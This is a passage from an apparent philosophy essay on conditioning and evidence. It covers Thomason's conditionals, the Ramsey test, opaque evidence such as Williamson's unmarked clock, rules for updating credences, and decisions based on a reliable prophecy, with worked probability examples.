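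In *Ramsey + Moore = God*, Chalmers and Hájek argue that the first test also approves conditionals that nobody should accept. They use *Moore's paradox*, named after G. E. Moore: the sentence "It's raining and I don't believe it" may be true, but you can't rationally believe it. The conditional "If p, then I believe p" passes the test for any claim p. If you accepted p and then asked yourself whether you believed it, you would have to say yes, since otherwise you would be accepting a sentence like the one about rain. If you accept every conditional of this form, you should think that you believe every truth. By similar reasoning, "If I believe p, then p" always passes, so you should also think that you are never wrong. Chalmers and Hájek conclude that the test and Moore's paradox together imply that rational people should credit themselves with the powers of a god.

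"If Sally is deceiving me, I'll find out" passes the first test, even though the probability that you find out, given that she is deceiving you, is only 0.05. Now suppose you are also a little paranoid, and when Sally is honest you wrongly become convinced 1% of the time that she is deceiving you. The probability that you are wrongly convinced is then 0.009, and the probability that you are rightly convinced is 0.005. If you do become convinced, the probability that you are right is only about 36%, but the other kind of conditional, "If I believe she is deceiving me, she is", still passes.

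Chalmers and Hájek note that the conditional-probability test avoids the problem with Thomason's sentences. Frank Jackson had already changed his own theory for a similar reason. He first held that you can properly assert "if A, B" when learning A wouldn't make you give up your belief in the conditional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later realized that this rules out good sentences such as David Lewis's "If Reagan worked for the KGB, I'll never find out". His revised theory requires only a high conditional probability.

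### Supposing without believing

The philosopher Isaac Levi held that supposing p puts you in the same state as believing it, and that this makes supposing useful, because you can try out a belief before you commit yourself to it. Willer proves that this can't be right if Thomason's sentences are ever acceptable. Suppose that Sally is deceiving you. Your suppositional state now includes the claim that she is deceiving you. By the Ramsey test, it also includes "I don't believe that she is", because you accept the conditional. But a reflective person who believes something also believes that she believes it. So if the state were a possible state of belief, it would also include "I believe that she is", and it would be contradictory, even though there is nothing contradictory about Sally deceiving you. Willer concludes that supposing something is not the same as adopting a state in which you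 believe it.

In this model, an agent has two sets of possibilities, one left open by her beliefs and current assumptions together, and the other by her beliefs alone. When she supposes that Sally is deceiving her, she removes the possibilities in which Sally is honest from the first set only. She checks "I believe it" against the second set, which still contains those possibilities, so the sentence is false. When she *learns* that Sally is deceiving her, she removes them from both sets, and the sentence becomes true. This explains why "If I learn that Sally is deceiving me, I do not believe it" sounds terrible.

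The model separates E from L(E), but it cannot represent the 5%. An agent who is undecided about p can accept "If p, I do not believe p" in this model whether she would be easy or hard to fool, because only her present beliefs matter. Pricing the contract requires possibilities that also differ in whether she finds out later, as the rows of the table do.

Willer also draws a more surprising conclusion, which is that *modus ponens* is unreliable. This is the rule that takes you from "if p, q" and p to q. He considers someone who accepts two premises:

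1. If Sally is deceiving me, I do not believe it.
2. It is not the case that Sally is deceiving me and I do not believe it.

Willer thinks rational people have to accept the second premise, which denies a Moorean sentence. Given modus ponens, the first premise implies that either Sally is honest or you don't believe she is deceiving you. The second implies that either she is honest or you do believe she is deceiving you. Together they imply that she is honest, so you could infer Sally's loyalty from her skill at deception, a result Willer blames on modus ponens.

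It seems better to blame the second premise. You can't rationally *believe* both that Sally is deceiving you and that you don't believe she is, but you can think this combination has some chance of being true. The contract is in effect a bet on it, and is worth $9.50. If "do not believe" means "never find out", the first premise has probability 0.95, the second has probability 0.905, and the conclusion has probability 0.9, which is the probability you gave to Sally's honesty to begin with. This is consistent with Adams's result that the improbability of a valid argument's conclusion is never more than the sum of its premises' improbabilities, since 0.1 is less than 0.145. On the conditional-probability reading, modus ponens remains valid and you learn nothing new about Sally.

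### Defending the test

Robert Stalnaker defends the Ramsey test by distinguishing supposing A from learning A. When you learn A, you normally also learn that you have learned it, but when you merely suppose A, you don't. Swanson, in *A Friendly Amendment to the Standard Analysis of Supposition*, mostly agrees but thinks this needs more explanation, because you do notice that you are supposing something. If you suppose that your business partner is cheating you, you know that you are treating this as true for the moment. Swanson says you accept these two things for different reasons. You accept that your partner is cheating you in order to reason from it. You accept that you are treating it as true because you have noticed yourself doing so, and you don't use that fact in the reasoning. He points out that asking someone to suppose that it's raining is different from asking her to suppose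 that it's raining and she believes it. If supposing something always included supposing that you believe it, the two requests would be equivalent.

The need to plan is a practical reason to side with Stalnaker and Swanson. Levi was right that supposing is useful for making plans, but some of the most useful plans are for things you won't notice, such as a carbon monoxide leak. The gas has no smell, so "If there's carbon monoxide in this room, I won't notice" is a good reason to buy an alarm. If you could suppose a leak only by supposing that you knew about it, you would picture yourself opening the windows and see no need for the alarm.

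In *God − Moore = Ramsey (A Reply to Chalmers and Hájek)*, Leitgeb (2010) also defends a version of the test based on supposing, and his doesn't need probabilities. He accepts that the version Chalmers and Hájek attack is incorrect, but calls it a good approximation. He adds that the conditional-probability test they suggest instead has similar problems unless it is read in terms of supposing. This warning matters for decisions too, because people often read P(q | p) as the probability they would give q after finding out p, and on that reading 0.95 is the wrong number for Sally.

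Soria Ruiz proposes instead that Thomason's sentences aren't really conditionals. He thinks the speaker means that she has no idea *whether or not* her coworkers hate her. His evidence is that the sentence changes its meaning if you rephrase it with "only if", and becomes nonsense if you reverse it: "If I know that my coworkers hate me, they don't hate me." He may be right about the grammar, but this doesn't help anyone price the contract. He also observes that if your coworkers hate you, life will probably go on as before, while if you *learn* that they hate you, you may quit your job, and these consequences differ however you classify the sentence.

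### Weirich's counterexamples

The problem also arises for sentences that aren't about belief. In *Conditional Probabilities and Probabilities Given Knowledge of a Condition*, Weirich (1983) argues against the common claim that the conditional probability of h given e is the probability h would have if you learned e. In his three counterexamples, h is about probabilities, possible future actions, and indicative conditionals, respectively. The first two can be illustrated with examples about rain, though these are not Weirich's own.

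Let e be the fact that it will rain this afternoon, in a place where rain usually comes without warning. For the first kind of counterexample, let h be the claim that at noon you will think rain unlikely. Given e, h is very probable, but if you learn e at eleven, h becomes very improbable. For the second kind, let h be the claim that you will take an umbrella. Given e, h is improbable, since you seldom see the rain coming, but once you learn e, h is nearly certain. (News about what your own act will cause is harder to handle, and is discussed with the reliable prophecy.) Lewis's sentence about Reagan can serve as an example of the third kind. Supposing that Reagan worked for the KGB, it is still very probable that if he did, you'll never find out. If you discovered that he did, you would reject this conditional.

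The third kind is the easiest to dispute, because it treats a conditional as a claim that has a probability of being true. Lewis proved that no proposition has a probability equal to P(B | A) in every possible state of belief, and some philosophers conclude that conditionals aren't true or false. Weirich briefly defends all three examples against the charge that the probabilities in them are illegitimate. The umbrella example doesn't depend on this dispute, because taking an umbrella is an ordinary event. Its probability changes because learning about the rain would cause you to take one.

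The reply to Hutchison, that you should condition on all your evidence, works here too. But it means nobody could ever correctly condition on e alone when pricing the contract or predicting the umbrella. Williams (2010) similarly argues in *Tenable conditionals* that an ideal agent can't add only A to her beliefs. Her beliefs about her own beliefs must change too, so A alone may never be her total information. If you conditioned only on Sally's deception, you would be certain she was deceiving you and 95% sure you would never find out.

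### Learning and supposing in experiments

Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, ran three experiments with Princeton undergraduates to test whether people treat learning and supposing differently when there is no such reason to. In the first, 20 students learned facts and 20 others supposed them. The experiment used five decks of 20 cards, and each card had a dog or a duck on one half and a green or yellow square on the other. One deck, for instance, had 9 green dogs, 2 green ducks, 6 yellow dogs and 3 yellow ducks. The experimenter showed each card for about half a second, too briefly to count, and the student then shuffled the deck and drew a card face down.

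For the learners, the experimenter uncovered one half of the card, chosen at random, and asked for the probability of a particular animal or colour on the other half. The supposers saw neither half and had to give the probability of, say, a dog, supposing that the card was green. Each supposer got the same questions as one of the learners. For the deck above, the correct answer to that question is 9/11 in both groups. Coarsening at random holds because the half to uncover is chosen at random.

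The second experiment repeated this with 40 new students and more lopsided decks. In the third, 60 students in three groups of 20 answered questions about the 1992 US presidential election. The experimenter looked up whether Bill Clinton had won a particular swing state, showed the learner the result, and asked how likely it was that he had won (or lost) another. Supposers answered the same questions while supposing that he had won or lost the first state, and a control group answered without learning or supposing anything about the first state.

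| Experiment | Measure of error | Learners | Supposers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: cards | average distance from the correct probability | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 2: lopsided decks | average distance from the correct probability | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 3: election | average squared distance from the outcome (1 or 0) | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The learner was more accurate in 16 of the 20 pairs in each card experiment, and in 17 of 20 in the election experiment. However, neither group consistently gave more extreme answers. Supposers' answers were further from 50% in the first experiment (by 0.19 on average, against 0.14), and learners' were in the second (0.23 against 0.18). Zhao and colleagues suggest the pattern reversed because the learners were more accurate and the second set of decks had more extreme true proportions.

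In the election experiment, the supposers hardly used what they were supposing. Their average answer was 0.53, close to the control group's 0.51, while the learners' average was 0.64. The supposers' error of 0.25 is what anyone would get by answering 50% every time. But some of the learners' advantage may have come from earlier results. Each learner saw a real result for each of five questions, so by the last question she knew how Clinton had done in five states, while the supposer knew none of those results. The card experiments don't have this problem, because every question used a different deck.

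None of these experiments tests Thomason's point. The animal on a card and the result in Ohio don't depend on what the student knows, so learning and supposing should have led to the same answers. The gap between them is a shortcoming in ordinary judgment. In Sally's case, the answers should differ. To test whether people see that, an experimenter would have to ask them about something that depends on what they know, such as the price of the contract before and after they find the letters.

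Zhao and colleagues think the supposers may have been unable to imagine the effect of really believing what they supposed. They ask whether you could say in advance what else you would think likely if people discovered lions roaming your neighbourhood. Most of us probably couldn't, which is a reason to distrust conditional probabilities worked out long before the event, even when they aren't about us.

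## The unmarked clock: evidence that does not say what it is

In the cases so far, the remedy was to condition on L(E) and not on E alone. That assumes you can tell what you've learned. The contestant could see which door the host had opened, and you could read Sally's letters. The philosopher Timothy Williamson devised a case where this is less clear. You glance at a distant clock that has one hand and no marks on its face. You can see roughly where the hand is, but not exactly.

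Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, use a simple version of the unmarked clock, with twelve possible hand positions. If the hand is at position n, the most you learn from one glance is that it's at n − 1, n or n + 1. So if it's at 10, you learn that it's at 9, 10 or 11. If you also learned that this was all you had learned, you could work out that the hand is at 10, because you learn exactly that only when it's at 10. But you can't place the hand exactly from one glance, so your evidence can't include the fact that it is all you learned.

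*Updating for Externalists* (Gallow 2018) sets out a more general argument. Suppose the strongest thing you learn is that the hand lies somewhere between x and y. You also know the limits of your eyesight, so you know that if the hand were exactly at y, you couldn't have ruled out positions just beyond y. If you knew that you had ruled them out, you could infer that the hand isn't at y, so you would have learned more than we supposed. Williamson concludes that you can have evidence without having evidence that you have it. Robert Stalnaker and Bernhard Salow instead deny that you know the limits of your eyesight so precisely.

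Evidence is *transparent* if, whenever E is your total evidence, E entails that E is your total evidence. *Internalists* about evidence think it is always transparent, and *externalists* deny this. In this section, L(E) means that E is the strongest thing you have learned, so if you learn that the hand is at 9, L(the hand is at 9, 10 or 11) is false.

The usual theory of learning assumes that the possible bodies of evidence form a *partition*, which means they divide the worlds into separate cells and you learn which cell you are in. On the clock, "9, 10 or 11" and "10, 11 or 12" overlap, so they don't form a partition. Overlap always makes evidence opaque. Take a world where two different bodies of evidence, E and F, are both true. At most one of them is your total evidence there, so suppose F isn't. Then when F is your total evidence, it leaves open that world, where F is not your total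 evidence.

Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, argues that such overlaps are common. When you turn on the radio, you might learn that it's raining in Singapore, but it could be raining there even if the radio reports something else. Evidence also overlaps when you might learn only P or might learn both P and Q, since P and Q together entail P. In Monty Hall the facts about the car overlapped in a similar way, but the contestant could tell which one he had learned by looking at the open door. Here you may have no comparable observation to tell you which evidence you received.

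### A bet that evidence makes worse

A model with three worlds illustrates the problems opaque evidence can cause. The worlds a, b and c each have probability 1/3. At b you learn that you are at b. At a you can rule out only c, and at c you can rule out only a. So you can rule out a when you are at b, but you can't rule out b when you are at a. Williamson's example of an illusion has the same asymmetry. Someone who sees a red wall in white light learns that it's red, but someone who sees a white wall in red light can't rule out that it's red.

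| World | Total evidence E | Credence in b given E | Credence in b given L(E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a or b | 1/2 | 0 |
| b | b | 1 | 1 |
| c | b or c | 1/2 | 0 |

Someone offers you a bet that wins $1.10 if you are at b and loses $1 otherwise. Without evidence, you expect to lose 30 cents (1/3 × $1.10 − 2/3 × $1), so you decline.

You should accept the bet if your credence in b is above 1/2.1, or about 0.48. If you condition on E, your credence in b is at least 1/2 in every world, so you accept everywhere. At a and c you calculate an expected gain of 5 cents. But accepting everywhere is the same as accepting without any evidence, and has an expected loss of 30 cents. If you instead condition on L(E), you accept only at b, for an expected gain of about 37 cents.

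In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of your decision. Let V(A | E) be the expected payoff of act A given E. Then

Σ P(E) × max V(A | E) ≥ max Σ P(E) × V(A | E) = max V(A).

The sums run over the possible bodies of evidence, and each maximum is over acts. The left side is what you can expect if you learn before choosing. It is at least as large as the middle, because choosing the best act for each E can't be worse than using one act for all of them. The middle equals the right side, the value of choosing now, only if each world belongs to exactly one body of evidence. In the three-world model, the probabilities of the bodies of evidence are 2/3, 1/3 and 2/3, which add up to 5/3 because b belongs to all three. At a, you give the win at b half the weight, although you won't receive it.

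If you know you'll condition on E and then face this bet, you should be willing to pay up to 30 cents to avoid the free evidence. But the harm depends on the odds. If the prize were 90 cents, you would accept only with a credence above 0.52, so you would bet only at b and expect to gain 30 cents. With a $1 stake, the evidence hurts you only when the prize is between $1 and $2.

The economist John Geanakoplos showed in 1989 that Good's result doesn't need a partition. Free evidence can't hurt a single decision-maker if her evidence is always true, she always has evidence of the evidence she has, and any two possible bodies of evidence either don't overlap or one contains the other. The three-world model meets the first two conditions but not the third, because "a or b" and "b or c" overlap and neither contains the other.

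### Conditioning on what you have learned

The L(E)s do form a partition, because in every world you have exactly one total body of evidence. Good's theorem therefore applies to an agent who conditions on them. Matthias Hild proposed this rule in 1998, a year before Hutchison's version, and called it *auto-epistemic conditioning*.

Hild supported it with a betting argument, while Schoenfield supports it with an argument about accuracy. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 for a truth and to 0 for a falsehood. Schoenfield uses measures of accuracy that are *strictly proper*, which means that every set of probabilities expects itself to be more accurate than any alternative. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace had proved in 2006 that conditioning on E gives the highest expected accuracy, but they assumed that the possible Es form a partition and that you learn only truths. Schoenfield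 points out that L(E) is then true exactly when E is. Without those assumptions, the expected accuracy of a rule is still the average, over all worlds, of how accurate it makes you there:

Σ P(w) × accuracy, at w, of the credences the rule assigns to the evidence you get at w.

Since the L(E)s always form a partition, Schoenfield can apply the theorem to them, and conditioning on L(E) comes out best.

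In the three-world model, we can measure inaccuracy by the squared distance between your credence in b and the truth. The average inaccuracy is 0.22 if you ignore the evidence, 0.17 if you condition on E and 0 if you condition on L(E). So conditioning on E makes you more accurate about b on average, even though it loses you money on the $1.10 bet. This is possible because the measure averages over bets at all possible odds, and that average can improve while your results over one range of odds get worse.

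Schoenfield makes explicit that under this rule, if you learn P, you must become certain that you learned P. Philosophers who deny that knowing something always puts you in a position to know that you know it will probably dislike this. The requirement looks especially severe in the clock case. "9, 10 or 11" is your total evidence only when the hand is at 10, so conditioning on L(E) makes you certain that it's at 10, even though the example assumes you can't tell exactly where it is.

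### Can you follow a rule about evidence you can't identify?

Aaron Bronfman objected to a similar rule in 2014, arguing that we should compare only rules that an agent can competently carry out. Schoenfield replies that this restriction is hard to state acceptably. You may have no way of knowing which rules you really can carry out, and restricting the comparison to rules you *believe* you can carry out gives strange results. Suppose you reasonably believe that, whatever evidence you receive, you will be unable to avoid being certain that your child is the best player on the team. In fact you are perfectly able to judge, and the evidence suggests that your child is mediocre. The restriction to rules you believe you can carry out would still require you to be certain that your child is the best.

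Schoenfield also argues that the theory idealizes how an agent processes information, not what information it has. We already expect an ideal agent who learns P to be certain of everything P entails. To condition on L(P), the agent only has to put an L in front of P and condition on the result.

This reply is persuasive for an agent who never misidentifies her evidence. When she looks at the twelve-position clock, she always conditions on exactly the right three positions. If the hand is at 10, she gives 9, 10 and 11 equal credence, so she is 2/3 confident that the position is odd. If it's at 11, she is 2/3 confident that the position is even. She always favors the wrong answer, so she will lose every time if she can choose between even-money bets on "odd" and "even". Yet anyone who could inspect her credences could work out the exact position of the hand. Her credences already track the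 position perfectly, so it doesn't seem unfair to ask her to use that information.

People with ordinary eyesight are not like this. Isaacs and Russell therefore distinguish *following* a rule from *planning* to follow it. In their model, you plan which credences to adopt for each possible state of the world. You then look, guess which state you are in, and adopt the credences you planned for it. With the hand at 10, you are equally likely to guess 9, 10 or 11. If you plan to condition on L(E), you become certain of whichever position you guess, and two times out of three that guess is wrong.

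The best plan depends on how you came to make each guess. A guess of 10 is equally likely to come from 9, 10 or 11, so you should plan to give each of them 1/3 when you guess 10. This is the same as conditioning on E. You are then 2/3 confident that the hand is at an odd position, and you are right two times out of three. You can therefore safely bet on odd or even with these credences, although the perfect observer lost every bet by conditioning on E.

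### When ordinary conditioning is a bad plan

Another of Isaacs and Russell's examples shows that conditioning on E isn't always the best plan. You are waiting in a café for an old friend, and the next person to come in is equally likely to be your friend or a similar-looking stranger. You are sure to recognise your friend. If a stranger comes in, you can't tell whether it's your friend, and you are equally likely to follow your plan for a friend or your plan for a stranger.

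Suppose the person coming in is equally likely to be your friend or a stranger. You always react to your friend as you planned to, but half the time that a stranger comes in, you react as you planned to for your friend. The best plan is then to have credence 2/3 that it's your friend when it is, and 0 when it's a stranger. The probability that your friend comes in and you react as planned for a friend is 1/2, and the probability that a stranger comes in and you react that way is 1/4, so the odds that it's your friend are two to one. You react as planned for a stranger only when it's a stranger. Conditioning on your evidence gives a different plan. It's natural to say that when you see your friend, your evidence is that it's your friend, and that when you see a stranger, your evidence leaves both possibilities open. Conditioning would therefore give you credence 1 that it's your friend in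 the first case and 1/2 in the second, but if you planned to do that, you would be certain that it's your friend half the time that a stranger comes in.

The table shows each rule's average inaccuracy in both examples. For the clock, inaccuracy is the sum of the squared errors for the twelve positions. For the café, it is the squared error of your credence that it's your friend.

| Rule | Clock: followed exactly | Clock: as a plan | Café: followed exactly | Café: as a plan |
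|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignore the evidence | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| condition on E | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| condition on L(E) | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.25 |
| best plan | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

Planning to condition on L(E) is worse than not looking at the clock at all. In the café, one body of evidence is nested inside the other, so Geanakoplos's result suggests that conditioning on E would help you if you could do it reliably. But planning to condition on E is worse than ignoring who comes in.

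Isaacs and Russell prove that, for guesses of this kind, conditioning on the true cell of a partition is the best plan exactly when you never mistake one cell for another and the state you guess within a cell does not depend on where in the cell you are. The second condition resembles coarsening at random. They think these conditions often fail, and that when they do, nothing plays the role that evidence has in the standard theory.

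Wolfgang Schwarz calls the guess a bizarre way to model conditioning, but he agrees that it lets us compare plans, and that someone who confuses E with nearby evidence may plan to condition and fail to do so. Isaacs and Russell say the guess needn't be a real psychological event, and treat it as a device for calculating which credences you'll end up with. *Superconditioning* (2024) takes a similar approach to cases where no proposition can express what the agent learned. It represents the change in credences as conditioning in a larger space of possibilities, and the agent needn't be able to consider the extra propositions. A theorist can therefore put something like L(E) into a model without implying that the agent has access to it.

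### Gallow's rule

Gallow also starts from the possibility of error. He compares an agent to someone in a closed room with a television screen and four buttons. The screen shows a number from 1 to 4, and she tries to press the matching button. Each button changes her credences, which are displayed outside the room, where she can't see them. Her hands shake, so she sometimes presses a neighbouring button without ever finding out. She can't choose which button she will press, but she can choose beforehand what each one does.

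To choose well, she should set each button to give the credences that are right on average when she presses it. Write L(F) for the fact that experience has taught her F, and U(E) for the fact that she updates as if it had taught her E. Gallow's rule is

P_new(H) = Σ P(H | L(F)) × P(L(F) | U(E)),

where the sum is over everything experience might have taught her. Suppose she presses the right button 80% of the time and each neighbour 10% of the time. If she updates on "2", she should be 80% confident of 2 and 10% confident of each of 1 and 3, and certain only that it isn't 4. For an agent who is sure of never making a mistake, the rule reduces to conditioning on L(E).

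In the three-world model, suppose you always recognise b, but 20% of the time when you are at a or c, you mistakenly update as if you were at b. You then update on "b" with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.2, or 7/15. You are at b in 5/7 of those cases, so under the rule your credence in b should be 5/7. That is high enough to accept the $1.10 bet, and your expected gain is about 23 cents. An agent who conditioned on L(E) and made the same mistakes would do equally well on this bet. But she would be certain she was at b whenever she updated on "b", so she would also accept a bet that wins $1 at b and loses $10 elsewhere, for an expected loss of $1.

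This example suggests that L(E) can be a useful guide even if you sometimes misjudge it. To gain from the $1.10 bet, you only need to avoid mistaking a or c for b at least 45% of the time. Being unable to identify your evidence perfectly doesn't justify acting as if you couldn't identify it at all.

Isaacs and Russell recommend the same credences as Gallow in many cases, but they disagree with him about what the theory should take as given. Gallow starts from a list of what experience might teach, and his agent errs only by responding properly to the wrong item. Isaacs and Russell want to allow for other failures. Suppose your brother will be 90% likely to get into a music school if he wins a competition, but you are too emotionally involved to hold a credence of 0.9. If you aim for high confidence, you become certain, and if you aim for a middling credence, you stay at 0.5. If you measure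 inaccuracy by squared error, aiming high is better when he wins, because its expected inaccuracy is 0.1, compared with 0.25 for staying at 0.5. A logarithmic measure gives an unlimited penalty for being certain of a falsehood, so on that measure you should stay at 0.5. The best plan for an agent with these limitations therefore depends on how bad you take the different errors to be.

### Defending ordinary conditioning

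Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, defends conditioning on E even when doing so predictably costs you money. She argues that ordinary conditioning is a bad plan but a good disposition. A plan for learning E takes effect only if you learn E, so when you make the plan you should consult P(H | L(E)). But when the time comes, you may not realise that you are in the situation you planned for, and then you know less about it than you did in advance. We can judge a disposition from outside, by whether someone responds coherently to what she has actually learned. Horowitz accepts that someone who responded to the further facts about her situation would be more accurate, but she thinks this is a difference between rationality and omniscience.

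This may explain why someone who accepts the $1.10 bet at a isn't being foolish. She is responding reasonably to "a or b". But this explanation doesn't help her decide beforehand whether to look at the evidence or whether to promise not to bet. For those decisions she needs the figure of −30 cents.

In *Bayes Is Back* (2025), Meehan and Zhang defend ordinary conditioning on grounds of accuracy. They accept that it isn't the most accurate rule in every opaque situation, but propose to judge rules by their total expected accuracy across all learning situations. Conditioning on E has the highest total among rules with *global evidential constancy*, which roughly means that they respond to the same evidence in the same way in every situation. Conditioning on L(E) lacks this property, because learning "a or b" makes you certain of a in the three-world model but would leave you undecided between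 a and b if "a or b" were a cell of a partition.

Their result is a good reason to use ordinary conditioning if you need one rule for every situation and can't adapt it, but it is less helpful when you know which situation you are in. In the three-world model you know the whole evidence structure beforehand, and a high average in other situations doesn't make up for the money you lose in this one.

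### The internalist reply

Internalists deny that these situations can arise for a rational agent. Gallow illustrates their reply with a ball under one of three cups. You might get to look under one cup, but you don't know which one, or whether you'll get to look at all. You could learn where the ball is, or only that it isn't under a particular cup, or nothing. "Not under cup 1" and "not under cup 2" overlap, because both are true if the ball is under cup 3. An internalist answers that you'll also notice how your own credences have changed. You can become certain that the ball isn't under cup 1, or that it isn't under cup 2, but you know you won't become certain of both. Once you include this introspective evidence, there are seven separate cells, and ordinary conditioning works.

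The same reply would work in the three-world model. At a, you notice that you are undecided between a and b. You know you would have been certain at b, so you conclude that you are at a. Conditioning on your enriched evidence then gives the same result as conditioning on L(E).

The person waiting in the café has tried treating the feeling of recognition as the evidence, and it doesn't work. When a stranger comes in and the feeling is ambiguous, it is also ambiguous whether the feeling is ambiguous. Schoenfield adds that internalists need two strong assumptions to make all evidence about experience. You must be certain that you never directly learn anything except facts about your own experience, and you must never miss such a fact when you could have learned it. But you could hear the newsreader tell you about Singapore in a British accent without noticing the accent, and small children apparently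 learn things about the world before they have the concepts to describe their experiences. Rescorla also objects that, outside some areas of psychology, scientists almost never use facts about their own mental states as evidence.

The internalist reply is more convincing for some of these examples than for others. Being certain is very different from being 50% confident, so it's hard to imagine someone at world a who couldn't tell she wasn't certain of b. But the difference between "9, 10 or 11" and "10, 11 or 12" is much smaller, and introspection may be no sharper than eyesight. Gallow says most externalists would accept that you have some introspective evidence in the cups example, which he uses because it's simple. The three-world model is also best read as a simplified illustration of a problem that would be subtler in real life.

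### Losing money and steering inquiry

If you condition on E in the three-world model, a trader can guarantee that you lose money. Suppose a ticket pays $6 if you are at b. Before you get any evidence, it's worth $2 to you, so you would sell one for $2.10. Afterwards, it's worth $3 to you at a and c and $6 at b, so in every world you would buy it back for $2.90 and lose 80 cents. The trader only needs to know that your evidence has arrived, not which world you're in. The prisoner lost a dollar on the same trade, but could have avoided it by considering which name the jailer had spoken.

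Philosophers call a set of bets like this a *Dutch book*. According to the abstract of a 2018 talk to Oxford's Jowett Society, a plan for updating is safe from Dutch books made over time if and only if it meets two conditions, transparency and reflectiveness. The speaker sees a conflict between this result and the attractive view that our evidence can include facts about the external world.

You could also exploit yourself by using opaque evidence to become more confident of whatever you like, as Salow describes. Gallow gives an example in which you are 1/3 confident that you are popular. You ask a friend who knows the truth to hide a ball under cup 2 if you are popular, and otherwise to toss a coin and hide it under cup 1 or cup 3. The friend must then show you an empty cup, but never cup 2. If you condition only on the shown cup being empty, your credence that the ball is under cup 2, and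 so that you are popular, rises to 1/2, as with the three prisoners. This happens whichever cup you are shown and whether or not you are popular. Each repetition doubles the odds, so your credence rises to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9.

Nobody thinks this is a rational way to find out whether you're popular. Salow concludes that evidence must always be transparent. Gallow argues instead that externalists should replace conditioning on E with his own rule, which makes this kind of steering impossible. Under his rule, the average of your possible future credences, weighted by how likely each is, equals your present credence. In the three-world model with 20% errors, that average is 7/15 × 5/7 = 1/3, your original credence in b. Conditioning on E without error would give an average of 2/3.

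A defender of ordinary conditioning might answer that you can't carry out the trick. When your friend lifts a cup, you can see which one it is, so you learn more than that the ball isn't there. You would have to arrange to learn that cup 1 is empty without being able to tell that you had learned this. Gallow thinks it would be implausible for an externalist to rule this out in principle. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, finds similar dangers when someone's later evidence no longer supports a belief that her earlier evidence supported. If she drops the belief, she is open to simple Dutch books, and she could manipulate her evidence to become more confident of things she would like to be true. He concludes that she should keep the belief.

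Being exploitable and being able to steer your own beliefs are also separate problems. An observer who always conditions on exactly the right three positions of the clock can't expect a glance to raise her confidence in any claim about where the hand is. Each position gets credence 1/3 after three of the twelve possible glances and 0 after the others, which averages to her starting credence of 1/12. She will still lose every even-money bet she takes on whether the position is odd or even.

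## The reliable prophecy: news about the effects of your own choice

Someone looking at the unmarked clock may be unsure what she has learned, but in the next case you know exactly what you have learned. The news concerns something your own choice affects. A source that is never wrong tells you that you will be ill tomorrow. You can take a medicine that costs 1, while being ill costs 10. The medicine lowers the chance of illness from 0.5 to 0.1. Should you take it?

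Without the warning, taking the medicine would be the better choice, since its expected value is −1 − 0.1 × 10 = −2 and the expected value of refusing it is −5. With the warning, you might reason that you will be ill anyway and may as well save the cost of the medicine. But you might also wonder whether you will be ill *because* you won't take it.

Conditioning on L(E) doesn't help this time. If the source warns everyone who will fall ill and nobody else, you learn that you will fall ill exactly when you will, so L(E) adds nothing to E.

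### Two calculations

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people in your position, half take the medicine, and hearing the warning doesn't affect who does. Anyone who falls ill with the medicine would also have fallen ill without it, so there are three kinds of people.

| Susceptibility | People | Ill with medicine? | Ill without it? | Warned, and take it | Warned, and refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
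| untreatable | 100 | yes | yes | 50 | 50 |
| treatable | 400 | no | yes | 0 | 200 |
| immune | 500 | no | no | 0 | 0 |

One way to calculate is to hold the illness fixed. Taking the medicine then gives −11 and refusing gives −10, so you should refuse. The records match these values. Of the 300 people the source warned, the 50 who took the medicine lost 11 each and the 250 who refused lost 10 each.

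The other way is to treat the warning as evidence about your susceptibility, and then ask what each act would do. Of the 300 people who hear the warning, 100 are untreatable and 200 are treatable, so you are untreatable with probability 1/3. If s stands for your susceptibility, your chance of illness with the medicine is

Σ P(s | warning) × P(ill | s, medicine) = 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3.

Taking the medicine is then worth −1 − 10/3, or about −4.3. Refusing is still worth −10, because everyone who hears the warning would be ill without the medicine, whether or not they are treatable. So you should take the medicine.

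### The order of conditioning and intervening

Both calculations condition on the warning and intervene on the medicine, but in different orders. In the first, you imagine giving the medicine to all 1,000 people and then look at those the source warns. It now warns only the 100 untreatable people, and all of them fall ill. In the second, you start with the 300 people who have heard the warning and imagine giving them all the medicine. A third of them still fall ill.

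The causal diagram shows why the order matters:

susceptibility → illness ← medicine

illness → warning

The warning is an effect of the illness, and the illness is partly an effect of the medicine, so your present evidence is downstream of the act you are choosing. In *Decision and foreknowledge* (2022), Gallow proves that the two orders agree when none of your evidence is downstream of the act. For example, suppose that instead of the warning you had a blood test showing you aren't immune. Of the 500 people who aren't immune, 100 are untreatable. Whichever step comes first, taking the medicine gives −3 and refusing gives −10.

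Illness is also a collider in this diagram, like the door that Monty Hall opens. Before the warning, taking the medicine is no evidence about your susceptibility. After the warning, everyone who takes the medicine is untreatable, compared with a fifth of those who refuse it. In the first calculation, this counts against the medicine, even though taking it can't make you untreatable.

The second calculation gives two thirds of its weight to situations in which the warning you have just heard was false or never came. If all 300 people took the medicine, 200 would stay well, and a source that is never wrong wouldn't have told those 200 that they would be ill. Gallow accepts this awkward result. When you consider a different choice, you would normally hold everything in its causal past fixed, including what you have heard. You can't do that here, because your choice helps to cause the warning,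 which may in turn influence your choice. He concludes that you should imagine a choice that doesn't depend on its past and work out what would follow from it.

It therefore matters how the source knows. If a doctor tells you that you will be ill because the infection has already gone too far for the medicine to stop it, −11 and −10 are the right figures and you should save your money. Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* (2021), points out that ordinary evidence like this can look like a prophecy if your model is too small. Suppose a journal article gives you a causal model with one variable for whether a person's lungs will blacken, and a scan shows that yours are already black. You know that black lungs stay black, but the model has no variable for their present state. You can only enter the fact that your lungs will be black, which the model treats as an effect of whether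 you smoke from now on.

### Inadmissible evidence

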